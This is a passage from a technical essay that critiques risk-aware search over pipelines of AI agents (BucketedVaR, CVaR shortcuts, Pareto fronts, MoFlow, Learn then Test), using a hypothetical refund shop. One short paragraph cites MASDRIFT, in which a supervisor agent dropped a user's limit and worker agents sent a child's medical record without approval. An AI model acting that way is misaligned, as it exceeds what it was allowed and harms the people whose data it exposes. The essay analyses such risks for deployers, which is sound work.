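| Budget | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $900 | $100 | $200 | $150 |
| 1% | $900 | $100 | $200 | $150 |
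| 2% | $0 | $100 | $200 | $150 |
| 3% | $0 | $100 | $200 | $0 |
| 4% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a budget of zero, an agent's VaR is its largest loss in the sample. On the upper path, the best division of the full 5% budget gives 2% to agent 1 and 3% to agent 2. Agent 1's VaR is then $0 and agent 2's is $100, so the path's estimate is $100. Giving agent 1 only 1% would raise the estimate to $900. On the lower path, the best division is 4% and 1%, which gives an estimate of $150.

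| Total budget | Upper path | Lower path | Path kept at the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $900 | $200 | Lower |
| 1% | $900 | $200 | Lower |
| 2% | $100 | $200 | Upper |
| 3% | $100 | $200 | Upper |
| 4% | $100 | $150 | Upper |
| 5% | $100 | $150 | Upper |

The algorithm returns the upper path with an estimated VaR of $100, which is correct here. An equal division would have given each agent 2.5% and raised the lower path's estimated VaR from $150 to $200, because agent 3 causes a loss in 4% of runs.

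In a larger graph, several partial paths meet at the same vertex. The algorithm keeps the best one for each budget and discards the rest, so it never has to list every complete path.

### What the theorems guarantee

Shabadi and Alur prove two theorems about the returned path p and its estimated VaR, q. The first concerns the danger that q is too low. With probability at least 1 − δ,

q ≥ the (1 − α − γ) quantile of the path's loss, where

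γ = |V| × √(ln(2(d + 1)²|V|² / δ) / 2n)

Here |V| is the number of vertices, and γ allows for sampling error. The theorem means that the path's loss exceeds q in at most a fraction α + γ of runs. The proof uses a standard bound on how much a sample's distribution can differ from the true one. It applies this bound to every quantile the algorithm might estimate, which produces the logarithm, and then adds up the errors along the path, which produces the factor |V|. The theorem does not require the agents to be independent, because the union bound holds without independence.

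This guarantee is very weak for realistic sample sizes. Shabadi and Alur compared the algorithm with an exhaustive search on four tasks. The largest had 13 vertices, and they used 10,000 samples and 100 buckets for it. With δ = 0.05, γ is about 0.39, so for α = 0.1 the theorem guarantees only that the loss exceeds the estimate in at most 49% of runs. In their measurements, the loss exceeded the estimate in 8.8% of runs. Reducing γ to 0.01 would take about 15 million samples per estimate. The proof also works with the number of agents on the path, eight here, in place of |V|, but γ would still be 0.24, and reducing it to 0.01 would still take nearly 6 million samples.

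A deployer can get a much better guarantee by using the algorithm only to choose a path and then testing that path on new requests. With no search, the same statistical bound on one path's loss needs only about 18,500 runs for an error of 0.01. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) describes a simple version of such a test for a fixed pipeline. The tester runs the pipeline on n requests, records each request's largest score at any stage, and sorts these scores. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the limit is the 951st smallest. The largest score for a new request from the same source will stay within this limit with probability at least 95%, however the stages depend on each other. That probability is an average over possible test samples, so a limit from one unlucky sample can be too low.

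Kotte tried the method on a three-stage pipeline that finds names in news text, matches them to a database and assigns each a type. The scores measured the models' uncertainty rather than harm. With a target of 90%, all three stages stayed within the limit for 96.4% of test sentences, compared with 93.4% when Kotte divided the budget equally and 86.5% when each stage had the full 10%. But with a target of 80%, the method reached only 76.6%. A test like this can confirm the risk of the chosen path but can't show that the search found the best one.

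The second theorem concerns how far the result can fall short of the best path. It assumes that the agents' losses are independent. As the number of samples and buckets grows without limit,

q ≤ the (1 − α + α²/2) quantile of the best path's loss

For α = 0.05, this is the 95.125th percentile of the best path's loss instead of the 95th. The small difference arises because the union bound counts a run twice if two agents exceed their limits in it. If the agents are independent, the chance that all of them stay within their limits is the product of the terms (1 − αᵢ), which is at most e^(−α) and therefore less than 1 − α + α²/2.

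A small difference in percentiles can still mean a large difference in dollars. Suppose two independent agents each cause a $20,000 loss in 2.53% of runs. At least one does so in 4.996% of runs, so the true VaR at the 5% level is $0. The union bound gives 5.06%, so the algorithm would return a VaR of $20,000. Overestimating the loss is safer than underestimating it, but it could make the shop reject a path that meets its limit.

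### Results on four control tasks

Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm in simulated environments with agents they had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They drew 10,000 samples for each estimate and compared the results with an exhaustive search that measured every path.

- In DroneNav, a drone can take either of two routes, one of which has larger obstacles. The loss is higher the closer the drone comes to an obstacle.
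- In 16-Rooms, an agent moves a point through a four-by-four grid of rooms. The graph is a chain of four diamonds, each with an upper and a lower way round, which gives 16 paths of eight agents.
- In Fetch, a robot arm grips an object, picks it up and moves it along one of two routes.
- In BoxRelay, a player with limited battery power carries one box to another room and then carries a second box from there to a target. The battery recharges when the player puts down the first box. The loss is the number of time steps for which the player carries a box, and there are three routes.

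BucketedVaR found the same path as exhaustive search on every task. To check the estimates, Shabadi and Alur ran the chosen path another 10,000 times and counted how often the loss stayed within the estimated VaR.

| Task | α = 0.2 (target 80%) | α = 0.1 (target 90%) | α = 0.05 (target 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneNav | 79.56% | 89.77% | 95.01% |
| 16-Rooms | 82.74% | 91.24% | 95.45% |
| Fetch | 80.45% | 90.92% | 95.40% |
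| BoxRelay | 81.79% | 90.90% | 95.46% |

The largest gap is 2.74 points, for 16-Rooms at α = 0.2, and no other exceeds 1.8. Exhaustive search missed the target by 1.26 points in the same case, so almost half of the gap is sampling error that would affect any method. The remaining 1.48 points are within the two-point limit in the second theorem at this risk level.

The best division of the budget was very unequal. For α = 0.1 in 16-Rooms, the eight agents received 1.6%, 0%, 1.0%, 2.3%, 1.9%, 1.1%, 0.7% and 1.4%. The second agent needed no budget because even its worst sampled run stayed within the path's limit.

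Shabadi and Alur also varied the numbers of samples and buckets. With 100 buckets and α = 0.1, the share of runs within the estimate soon settled at about 91% as they raised the number of samples from 500 to 10,000. Using too few buckets caused more trouble, especially in 16-Rooms. With five buckets and eight agents, at least three agents must have a budget of zero, so their worst sampled runs can determine the whole estimate.

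A further experiment repeated the best 16-Rooms path up to five times, making chains of up to 40 agents. The estimate stayed accurate, but each repetition used separately drawn runs, so the losses of different repetitions were independent by design. Each chain also had only one route, so the experiment tested the estimate and not the search.

### How many runs the search takes

The running time is at most proportional to n(d + 1)²|V|². There are |V|(d + 1) pairs of a vertex and a budget, and for each pair the algorithm may consider up to |V|(d + 1) earlier pairs, with n samples each time. The running time grows much more slowly than the number of paths, which can double with every added diamond.

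On small graphs, though, the algorithm can take more agent runs than exhaustive search. The published pseudocode draws a new batch of samples for every combination of an edge, a total budget and an earlier budget. With 100 buckets, that makes 5,151 batches of 10,000 samples for each of the 16 edges in 16-Rooms, or about 824 million runs. Exhaustive search needs 16 paths × 8 agents × 10,000 samples, or 1.28 million runs. Reusing the same batch for many budgets can reduce the first figure to 16 million or less, but 16 million is still over ten times as many as exhaustive search might need.

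In a longer chain of diamonds, a search that reuses its batches starts to save runs at eight diamonds (256 paths), and one that doesn't reuse them starts at 14 (16,384 paths). The experiments are good evidence that the estimates are accurate, but not that the algorithm saves work, because none of the four tasks has more than 16 paths. The slides' claim that it "scales efficiently to big graphs" is based on the formula for the running time.

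Simulated runs take little compute, and all the experiments ran on one computer with a single graphics card. A shop would pay for every run of a language model and might also pay someone to score it. With a few dozen candidates, the shop would probably do better to test each one directly, which also avoids the algorithm's approximations.

### Getting CVaR from the same search

CVaR is the average of VaR over all risk levels from 0 to α. By the time BucketedVaR finishes, it has stored the smallest VaR it found at each bucket, and Shabadi and Alur average these values:

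CVaR_α ≈ (1/d) × (VaR_α/d + VaR_2α/d + … + VaR_α)

This worked well in BoxRelay, where the losses are numbers of time steps:

| Risk level | VaR, BucketedVaR | VaR, exhaustive | CVaR, BucketedVaR | CVaR, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 151 | 148 | 180.5 | 179.9 |
| 0.1 | 176 | 175 | 211.0 | 210.6 |
| 0.05 | 210 | 208 | 246.3 | 246.3 |

(The published CVaR figures for DroneNav are about 17.65, while its VaR figures are about −0.33. The two sets can't be on the same scale, so they provide no useful check.)

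The shortcut has a flaw that doesn't show up in these results. It stores the VaR of whichever path is best at each level, and the best path can change from one level to the next. In the refund example, the lower path is best at 1% and the upper path is best from 2% to 5%. The average of the five stored values is (200 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 100)/5, or $120. With very fine buckets, the average would be $140.

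No real path has a CVaR that low. On the upper path, the worst 5% of runs are 2% that lose $900 and 3% that lose $100, so the CVaR is $420. On the lower path it is $190. The shortcut combines the lower path's smaller losses in the very worst runs with the upper path's smaller losses in the moderately bad ones, but the shop has to pick one path. The algorithm would also return the upper path, whose CVaR is more than twice the lower path's.

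A similar mistake affected years of research on Markov decision processes. Many algorithms searched for the policy with the best CVaR by finding the best action separately for each risk level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can fail no matter how finely the risk levels are divided.

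A policy's CVaR can be written as an average over the situations it may reach, each with its own risk level. The right levels are those that make the chosen policy look worst. The faulty method instead picks the best action for every possible level before the levels are known, so it can combine actions that no single policy would take, and the result is again too optimistic.

Hau and colleagues also proved that searching by risk level does work for VaR. Their proofs don't apply to BucketedVaR because in their setting, unlike in an agent graph, a policy can react to what has happened so far and the rewards add up. The proofs still point to the same difference between the two measures.

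*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) goes further and constructs a decision process in which no single policy of the kind these algorithms use is best at every starting risk level. The paper recommends training a policy for the level that matters. A shop should likewise choose α before it searches, because the best pipeline for the worst 5% of runs may not be the best for the worst 1%.

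The shop can partly remedy the mixing of paths by testing each path that the algorithm kept at the finish as a whole and comparing their CVaRs. In the example, this would correctly pick the lower path. It could still miss a path that comes a close second at every level but has the best CVaR overall.

### Whether agents' losses are independent

Shabadi and Alur's second theorem assumes that losses are independent. They argue that this assumption is reasonable when the losses measure how an agent behaves rather than how well it does its task, which they consider true of all their benchmarks. They add that the estimates stayed accurate even though they had not formally proved independence, so it may be possible to relax the assumption.

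The argument confuses independence from task success with independence between agents' losses. An agent's loss can be unrelated to task success and still be related to another agent's loss. For example, the same confusing refund request might lead to losses from both agents' behaviour, with the first approving too much and the second sending the customer's details to the wrong address.

The benchmarks don't fit the description very well either. In 16-Rooms and Fetch, the loss is the negative of the reward for completing each part of the task, so it does measure performance. In BoxRelay, an agent's loss can include the time for which the previous agent carried the same box. The accurate estimates on these tasks therefore support the algorithm more than the assumption, and suggest that the algorithm can be accurate despite some dependence.

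To find out how much, Shabadi and Alur simulated chains of agents with artificial losses:

Lᵢ = ρC + √(1 − ρ²) × Xᵢ

C is a random number shared by all the agents, and Xᵢ is specific to agent i. Both follow the standard normal distribution. The losses are independent at ρ = 0 and identical at ρ = 1. The estimates stayed reasonable up to ρ = 0.5 but failed at ρ = 1.

In the formula, ρ is the weight of the shared part, and the correlation between two agents' losses is ρ². The result at ρ = 0.5 therefore covers pairs of agents whose losses have a correlation of only 0.25, not 0.5.

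Higher correlations make the algorithm overestimate risk. With eight identical losses and α = 0.1, its best option is to give each agent a budget of 1.25%, so it reports the 98.75th percentile of the shared loss instead of the 90th. For a standard normal loss, that is 2.24 instead of 1.28. The reported risk is still a valid upper limit, but a path whose agents all fail in the same runs looks worse than it is, and the search may choose a riskier path whose agents fail separately.

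*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) provides some evidence on how dependent language models are in practice. In Li's pipeline, one stage classified network traffic and the next identified the type of attack. Each stage returned a set of possible answers and failed if the correct one was not in the set. Across six open models and two datasets, the correlation between the two stages' failures averaged 0.30 and ranged from about 0 to 0.78. These are correlations of failures rather than losses, so they aren't directly comparable with the simulation, but they show that a deployer can't assume that dependence is weak.

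Li also compared pairs of stages that used the same model with pairs that used different models. The dependence came from inputs that were hard for both stages, and sharing a model had no clear additional effect. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found much stronger dependence between two copies of one model. Either way, changing the model at one step would not be enough to make the losses independent.

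The union bound was only moderately loose in this pipeline. Li divided an error budget of 10% between the two stages, and both were right in 92.7% of cases on average, against a target of 90%. Directly measuring failures of the whole pipeline gave a limit 13.7% lower than the union bound when the sample of joint results was large enough, but a worse limit when it was too small. A method that used only separate guarantees for each stage and a limit on their overlap gained just 0.6%. Most of the benefit of knowing about dependence therefore comes from testing the stages together, which a shop can do once the search has narrowed to one path.

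### Partial paths that the search discards

The algorithm evaluates a partial path only by the harm done so far. This can go wrong when an agent that does no harm itself leaves the next agent in a dangerous position.

Suppose two designs for handling a request lead to the same payment agent. The quick design never loses more than $50, but it often leaves out part of the customer's history. The thorough design can lose $60 and always passes on the full history. The search keeps the quick design at every budget because $50 is less than $60. The payment agent then loses $1,000 in 10% of runs because of the missing history, whereas after the thorough design it would lose at most $80. The search therefore returns a path with a VaR of $1,000 even though one with a VaR of at most $80 was available.

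The reported figure of $1,000 is accurate, because the algorithm tests the payment agent on the outputs it actually receives. The mistake is in the choice of path, so testing the chosen path again would not reveal it. The second theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that an agent's losses follow the same distribution whichever agents came before it.

Such cases may be common in teams of language models. In MASDRIFT, a supervisor delegated a task without including the user's limit, and its workers then sent a child's medical record without approval. If the loss counts only forbidden actions, the supervisor's own loss is zero.

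The control tasks would probably not expose this problem. In 16-Rooms, Shabadi and Alur trained each agent on the positions where the previous agent had finished, so every agent had practiced the handovers it would face. A company that connects ready-made models can't assume they have had this practice.

One way to reduce the danger is to keep the best two or three partial paths for each budget, which takes more runs. Another is to include dangerous handovers in the loss, for example by adding a penalty when an agent leaves out the customer's history. The shop must then know in advance which omissions matter.

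### The missing measure of success

The search assumes that every path can achieve the goal, so its objective has no term for task success. If the shop had put an agent in the graph that refused every refund request, the search would select it because it would never lose money.

Among the shop's four candidates, minimising CVaR would select C despite its low success rate, while minimising VaR might well select A, which has the highest CVaR.

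Shabadi and Alur designed DroneNav to show what their method adds to an earlier one that maximises the chance of success. The drone is certain to reach its goal by either route, so the earlier method ranks them equally. BucketedVaR picks the route with the smaller obstacles. The example is a good argument for considering risk when two options are equally likely to succeed, but it doesn't show how much chance of success to give up for a safer route.

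The assumption that every path achieves the goal doesn't fully hold even in the experiments. In Fetch, a run that completes every part of the task has a loss of zero or less. The best path's VaR at α = 0.2 was about 0.03, so even on that path the robot arm must have failed at some part of the task in more than a fifth of runs. The search still took these failures into account because the loss in Fetch includes task performance. It would have ignored them if the loss had measured only harm.

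A deployer can measure each path's success and require a minimum rate, but the algorithm can't easily include that requirement. It keeps only the least risky partial path for each budget, so it may already have discarded a slightly riskier one that would have met the minimum.

### Use with language models

The agents in these experiments were all control policies, not language models. For a robot, a program can calculate the distance to an obstacle exactly and for free. Shabadi and Alur point out that a language-model agent may have no well-defined loss function, in which case a deployer has to rely on an AI judge or human reviewers, who can be expensive and inconsistent.

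A judge's false alarms are especially harmful to this method because the union bound adds them up across agents. If a judge wrongly reports serious harm in 1% of each agent's runs, the false alarm rates on a path with six agents add up to 6%. That exceeds a 5% budget however the budget is divided, so the algorithm will report a serious VaR for a path that may never have done serious harm. A longer path will also look riskier than a short one because the judge has more traces to misread.

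Shabadi and Alur suggest building BucketedVaR into existing software for agent workflows. The closest later work on language models, *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), divides a risk budget among the stages of a pipeline that the deployer has already fixed. In this pipeline, a cheap model answers a question if it is confident enough, and otherwise passes it to a second model, which can pass it to a third. The risk is the share of all questions that a model is confident enough to answer but gets wrong.

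At most one model gives the accepted answer to each question, so the stages' contributions to this risk add up exactly. If a stage accepts its answers to 10 out of 100 questions and two are wrong, its error rate is 20% but its contribution is 2%. Dividing the budget among the stages therefore avoids the waste that the union bound causes when agents fail together. This doesn't work for the refund pipelines, because several agents handle the same request and more than one can do harm.

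Sun and colleagues use separate data for designing the candidate divisions, choosing among them and checking the winner. They switch the pipeline on only if every stage passes its own check, and otherwise use a fallback. On three standard sets of test questions, the division they chose gave between 11% and 47% more accuracy per unit of cost than an equal division. These results used a total error budget of 45%, which allows almost half of all answers to be wrong and is far too permissive for payments. The method also limits the average error rate without accounting for how much harm each error does.

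This method does account for task success, because it compares accuracy and cost among divisions designed to stay within the risk budget. It can do so because the order of the models is fixed and there are few candidates.

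## Rules for trading success against risk

BucketedVaR does not account for task success, so a deployer who cares about success as well as risk still needs a rule for choosing a candidate based on both. The first step is to drop any candidate that another clearly beats.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One composition dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose the shop had a fifth candidate, E, with 85% success and a CVaR of $700. B would dominate E, because B completes 90% of tasks and has a CVaR of $596. The shop could drop E without deciding how much a percentage point of success is worth. The compositions that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. Switching from one of them to another improves one measure only by worsening another.

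A, B, C and D are all on the front when measured by success and CVaR. Each step from C to D to B to A adds five points of success and some risk. The front depends on the measures, though. If the shop used VaR instead of CVaR, A would dominate the other three.

Dominance can rule out a design on one task but not on another. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written workflows, which follow fixed steps, with agents that plan their own steps. Averaged over 19 tasks, the fixed workflows dominated, scoring 64% at $0.70 per hundred cases while the self-planning agents scored 56% at $1.66. But on the retail part of τ-bench, the task closest to a refund service, the fixed workflow scored 52% for $4.75 and the self-planning agent scored 56% for $7.03. Neither dominates there, so a shop would still have to weigh the higher score against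 the higher cost.

### Five rules and what they select

| Rule | Formula | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected net value | Maximise v × success − E[L] | v = $50 per completed task | C |
| | | v = $500 | B |
| Weighted sum | Maximise k × success − CVaR | k = $40 per percentage point | C |
| | | k = $100 | B |
| | | k = $400 | A |
| Highest success under a risk cap | Maximise success, with CVaR ≤ cap | Cap of $1,000 | B |
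| | | Cap of $500 | D |
| Lowest risk above a success floor | Minimise CVaR, with success ≥ floor | Floor of 85% | D |
| | | Floor of 92% | A |
| Strict priority | Minimise CVaR, then maximise success | | C |
| | Maximise success, then minimise CVaR | | A |

Expected net value expresses both success and risk in money. If a completed request is worth $50 to the shop, C is worth 0.80 × $50 − $2 = $38 per request, D $22.50 and B $13.20, while A loses $57.50. The rule is right for a company that can absorb any single loss, but it uses the mean, which hides tail risk.

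A weighted sum replaces the mean with CVaR, so rare large losses count for more. The weight is hard to choose. A manager can probably say what a completed refund is worth, but few people know how much CVaR, in dollars, they would accept for one more percentage point of success. The weight also doesn't correspond directly to anything in the accounts, because CVaR averages losses over the worst 5% of runs instead of measuring cost per request.

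A risk cap is easier to explain to a board or an insurer, and it can select any composition on the front. But differences in risk below the cap don't affect the choice. With a cap of $1,000, a pipeline with 91% success and a CVaR of $999 would be chosen over B, although it adds $403 of CVaR for one point of success. Small changes in the cap can also have large effects. Lowering it from $600 to $590 would switch the shop's choice from B to D, which has a success rate five points lower.

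A success floor has the opposite weakness, since it sets no limit on risk. With a floor of 92%, only A qualifies, and the rule would still select A if its incidents cost $20 million each. A floor makes most sense when somebody else has set it, such as in a contract that requires the service to resolve 85% of requests.

Both rules are already in use for running costs. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOPE, a system that minimises the cost of running a pipeline while keeping quality above a threshold, and VineLM, which maximises accuracy within a budget for cost or delay.

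Strict priority uses the second measure only to break ties on the first. Exact ties on CVaR are rare, so putting risk first usually means ignoring success, as BucketedVaR does. The rule works much better when the first measure is pass or fail. If the shop first requires that a $20,000 incident be impossible, C and D both pass, and the shop then chooses D for its higher task success.

Some evaluators avoid weights by adding up ranks. *AgentS4D* (2026) compared twenty combinations of language models and agent software by how often attacks on them succeeded and how many tasks they completed. It ranked the twenty on each measure and added the two ranks. The combination with the best total completed 96.65% of tasks, but attacks on it succeeded 58.13% of the time. Five of the twenty were on the Pareto front. This method can't choose among the shop's candidates, because their order by success is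 the reverse of their order by risk, so each has a rank sum of five. Candidates always tie in this way when all of them are on a two-measure Pareto front and no two are equal on either measure. Their rank sums can differ only because of whichever dominated candidates are also in the comparison.

### Why no weighted sum selects D

On a chart with success on the horizontal axis and CVaR on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with a slope that depends on the weight k. The candidate with the best weighted sum is the last one this line touches as it slides towards high success and low risk.

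No weight gives D the highest score. Its 85% success rate is halfway between C's 80% and B's 90%, but its CVaR is $400, which is $82 more than the $318 average of C's $40 and B's $596. D's score is therefore always $82 below the average of the scores of B and C, so at least one of them beats it. C scores highest when a percentage point of success is worth less than $55.60 of CVaR, B between $55.60 and $300.80, and A above $300.80. D also never has the highest expected net value, because its mean loss is $20 and the midpoint between the mean losses of B and C is $16.90.

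A shop with a cap of $500 has good reason to choose D, but no choice of weights would lead it there. One remedy is Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far each candidate falls short of the best success and the best CVaR, and selects the candidate whose larger shortfall is smallest. The best success among the four is 95% and the best CVaR is $40, so D falls short by 10 percentage points and $360. If the shop counts each missing point as $40, D's larger shortfall is $400, compared with $556 for B, $600 for C and $2,060 for A, so the rule selects D. Because the shortfalls depend on the best value of each measure, adding an extreme new candidate can change the choice among the old ones.

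Missing points like D may matter little when there are many candidates. Across eight sets of agent configurations, Xie and colleagues found that weighted sums of quality and cost could reach configurations covering over 99.9% of the trade-offs on the full front. With only four candidates, the gaps between them are much wider.

### Splitting requests between two pipelines

The shop could also send each request to B or C at random, with equal chances. Success would be 85%, the same as D's. If 2,000 requests were split evenly, B would cause one loss of $20,000 and 59 of $200, and C would cause ten of $200. The worst 5% of runs would be the 70 with losses and 30 without. Their losses would total $33,800, for a CVaR of $338 per run.

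The mix has the same success rate as D and a CVaR $62 lower, so D is no longer on the front if the shop allows mixing. With a cap of $500, the shop could send 77% of requests to B and the rest to C, for a success rate of 87.7% and a CVaR of about $499.

The figure is $338 rather than the $318 on the straight line because CVaR is calculated from the worst runs of the whole service. Averaging the two separate CVaRs uses the worst fifty runs from each pipeline, which leaves out ten of B's $200 losses and includes forty harmless runs from C. The worst hundred runs overall include those ten losses, which adds $2,000 to the total, or $20 per run.

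In general, the CVaR of a mix of pipelines is at least the weighted average of their individual CVaRs, and it can be higher than any of them. Suppose one pipeline loses $400 on every run and another loses $4,000 in 0.5% of runs. Both have a CVaR of $400, but an equal mix has a CVaR of $580. A deployer who wants to mix pipelines should calculate the CVaR of the mix itself.

Mixing makes sense when the shop bears the losses and cares about their total. It is unacceptable when the shop has promised each customer the cap, because a customer whose request goes to B faces B's CVaR of $596. The mix can also still cause B's worst incident, a leak of customer records, at a rate of one in 2,000 requests. D never causes such leaks, so a shop that wants to rule them out should take D.

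Another objection to random assignment is fairness. Two customers with the same request would have different chances of a correct refund, which might be hard to defend to a regulator. A fraudster who fails with one pipeline would also have a reason to try again, hoping to reach the other.

### How current systems search for a front

With hundreds of possible compositions, finding the front is itself a search problem. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) builds agent workflows with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of design decisions and spends more effort on branches that have done well. Ordinary versions store one score at each point in the tree. MoFlow stores a set of trade-offs. Each trial goes as follows:

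1. MoFlow draws a random set of weights for its five objectives.
2. Starting from an empty workflow, a language model proposes up to four next steps, such as adding a solver or running several attempts and keeping the best. The search picks one that has done well for similar weights.
3. The model turns that step into a specific version, for example by giving the solver a particular role. The same step can lead to up to three versions.
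4. Once the workflow is complete, MoFlow runs it on test problems and measures all five objectives.
5. It passes the results back up the tree. Each point keeps every result that no other result below it dominates.

One search can then serve any set of weights, because the user only has to look up the matching workflow. On a set of software repair tasks, the workflows ranged from a single repair step using 25,000 tokens to four steps using 194,000.

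The five objectives are accuracy, number of tokens, number of sequential model calls, consistency over repeated runs, and robustness to rewording. Lu and colleagues measured the quality of a front by its hypervolume, which is the size of the region (an area when there are two objectives) that the front dominates, bounded by a deliberately bad reference point. Over six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and question answering, the version that runs workflows during the search had an average hypervolume 10.9% above that of the best competing method, and a version that only predicts the workflows' results was 12.8% above it.

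The comparison favored the competing methods in one respect, because Lu and colleagues reran each of them for all eleven sets of test weights, which MoFlow was never given. But the competitors were built for only one or two objectives, and about 60% of the first version's advantage over the best competitor comes from a single coding benchmark. The predicting version used about 3 million tokens per search, compared with 116 to 597 million, but it had learned from 801 workflows that the first version's searches had already run on the same six benchmarks.

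Xie and colleagues studied a narrower question, which model to use for each role in a fixed workflow. Their eight test cases had two to five roles and up to 1,681 assignments of models to roles. Their method makes use of the fact that assignments that are expensive to run are also expensive to test. Two search procedures, one looking for high quality and the other for low cost, take turns choosing an assignment to test on a few more questions, and they share all results. The method then recommends the assignments on the front according to cautious estimates, which put quality slightly below the prediction and cost slightly above it.

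On a data transformation task with five roles, this method found 98% of the front at 10% of the cost of testing everything, and 97% of its recommendations were on the front. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, it found only 58% of the front at 10% of the full cost and 74% at 30%, but nearly all its recommendations were correct. A deployer who needs only one good option could therefore stop early, but finding every option would take more testing.

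Kumar and colleagues searched for configurations with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002. Each configuration is a list that gives a method and a model for each step. The search combines the lists of good configurations, changes some entries at random, runs the results on validation data, and keeps a varied set of configurations that no other dominates on quality and cost. For a task about basketball contract rules, this set included hand-written workflows that used a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for some or all of their steps.

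### Whether the fronts hold up on new tasks

A front is especially prone to selection bias because each point on it was chosen for scoring better than its rivals on the search data. Lu and colleagues compared hypervolume on the problems used in the search with hypervolume on new ones. On five benchmarks, hypervolume on the new problems was between 66% and 93% of that on the search problems. On the sixth it was 195%, because the search problems happened to be harder. With only ten or twenty problems in a search, differences in difficulty between the two sets can easily outweigh the bias.

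Xie and colleagues had a better result on new queries for two of their tasks. The configurations their method recommended at 30% of the full search cost kept at least 99.93% of the hypervolume of the front on those queries. They included only two thirds of the configurations on that front, so the missing ones must have been close to others that the method recommended.

The NSGA-II search ranks configurations by their validation results, so a deployer should score its front again on new data before relying on it. Some of the workflows available to that search also have optimistic scores. One learning method rewrote each workflow over five rounds, and Kumar and colleagues report the best round's score on the same data used to choose that round. The strongest version's 76% average, compared with 55% for hand-written workflows, is therefore probably somewhat too high.

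### Adding tail risk to the search

These three searches optimize for quality, cost, speed and stability, and none of them measures harm. A safety check can therefore only make a workflow look worse, because it uses tokens, takes time and occasionally blocks a correct action, while the leaks it prevents don't improve the score. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy, energy use and delay on five software tasks. Only one of the 66 configurations on the fronts had a full team of agents. A second agent that reviews payments would probably do badly in such a comparison even if it prevented every incident.

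Searches also remove parts the designer wanted to keep. On three of the tasks that Kumar and colleagues studied, their learning methods produced programs that used ordinary code instead of the tools provided. Most of these programs worked on new cases, so dropping the tools was often an improvement. But if one of the unused tools had been an identity check, the score would not have shown the loss. Until harm is one of the search's objectives, a deployer should make safety checks a fixed part of every candidate.

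AgentS4D measures harm by how often attacks succeed, not by how much damage they do. To search for low tail risk, a system would have to record the loss in every run and keep the individual figures, whereas MoFlow passes only averages up its tree.

The searches would also need far more runs. MoFlow runs each workflow six times on up to twenty problems, for 120 runs at most. A pipeline like A would have a 55% chance of completing all 120 without a $20,000 incident. Kumar and colleagues cut costs up to eightfold by storing each model's answer and reusing it whenever the same input recurs. For tail risk, this would defeat the purpose of repeated runs, because once a good answer was stored, a rare bad answer to the same input could never appear.

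MoFlow's search is also too optimistic about random design steps. When a step can lead to several versions of a workflow, the search keeps the best results from any of them, as if the version could be chosen. Suppose that adding a payment agent leads half the time to a version that checks the order record, with a CVaR of $40, and half the time to one that does not, with a CVaR of $2,100. If the two have the same success rate, the search keeps only the $40 result. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this optimism and point out that it affects only which workflow the search produces, since all their reported results come from actual runs. However, MoFlow draws the version at random again when a user asks for a workflow, so the user could get the $2,100 version. A shop would have to save the exact version that did well and test it.

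MoFlow uses weighted sums both to guide its search and to look up answers, so it would pass over D. Its tree does keep results like D's, because it discards only dominated ones. Changing the lookup to return the highest success under a cap would therefore be a fairly small change, but the search would still spend little effort on finding such points.

### Certifying that a choice meets a cap

Suppose the shop has settled on a cap of $1,000 and has tested many candidates. Some will appear to meet the cap only by luck. Testing a single favourite on new data avoids this, but the shop may want several approved options. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the problem as a series of statistical tests:

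1. For each candidate, start from the assumption that its risk is above the cap.
2. Calculate a p-value from the test runs. This is an upper limit on the chance of seeing results at least this good if the risk really were above the cap.
3. Approve the candidates with sufficiently small p-values, using a threshold that allows for the number of tests.
4. Choose freely among the approved candidates.

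The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every approved candidate meets the cap. The deployer chooses δ, often 5% or 10%. Because the guarantee covers all approved candidates at once, the shop can pick the one with the highest success, even if it measured success on the same runs.

There are two common ways to set the threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which is the union bound again, divides δ by the number of candidates. Fixed sequence testing orders the candidates from most to least promising before looking at the data, then tests each at the full δ until one fails. It needs no correction because a false approval requires the first unsafe candidate in the sequence to pass, and the chance of that is at most δ.

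Learn then Test is mainly designed for the average of a loss with a known maximum, but a CVaR cap can take this form. For any fixed amount q,

CVaR_α(L) ≤ q + (1/α) × E[max(L − q, 0)]

With q = $200 and α = 0.05, a candidate meets the $1,000 cap if its average excess over $200 is at most 0.05 × $800 = $40. For A, B and C, only the $20,000 incidents exceed $200, each by $19,800, so these candidates meet the cap if incidents happen in at most 0.2% of runs. B meets it with a true rate of 0.1%, but A, at 0.5%, does not.

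The table shows hypothetical results for 10,000 test runs per candidate and δ = 5%. A candidate exactly at the limit would have about twenty incidents.

| Method | Most incidents allowed | Chance that B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, with C and D before B | 12 | 79% |
| Bonferroni, 4 candidates | 10 | 58% |
| Bonferroni, 216 candidates | 6 | 13% |

A has almost no chance of passing by any of these methods. C and D would almost certainly pass, so the shop would lose five points of success if it failed to approve B. A candidate needs a comfortable margin to pass. If the cap were $600, B's true CVaR of $596 would meet it, but the shop could not feasibly do enough runs to prove this and would end up with D.

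### Testing only the front

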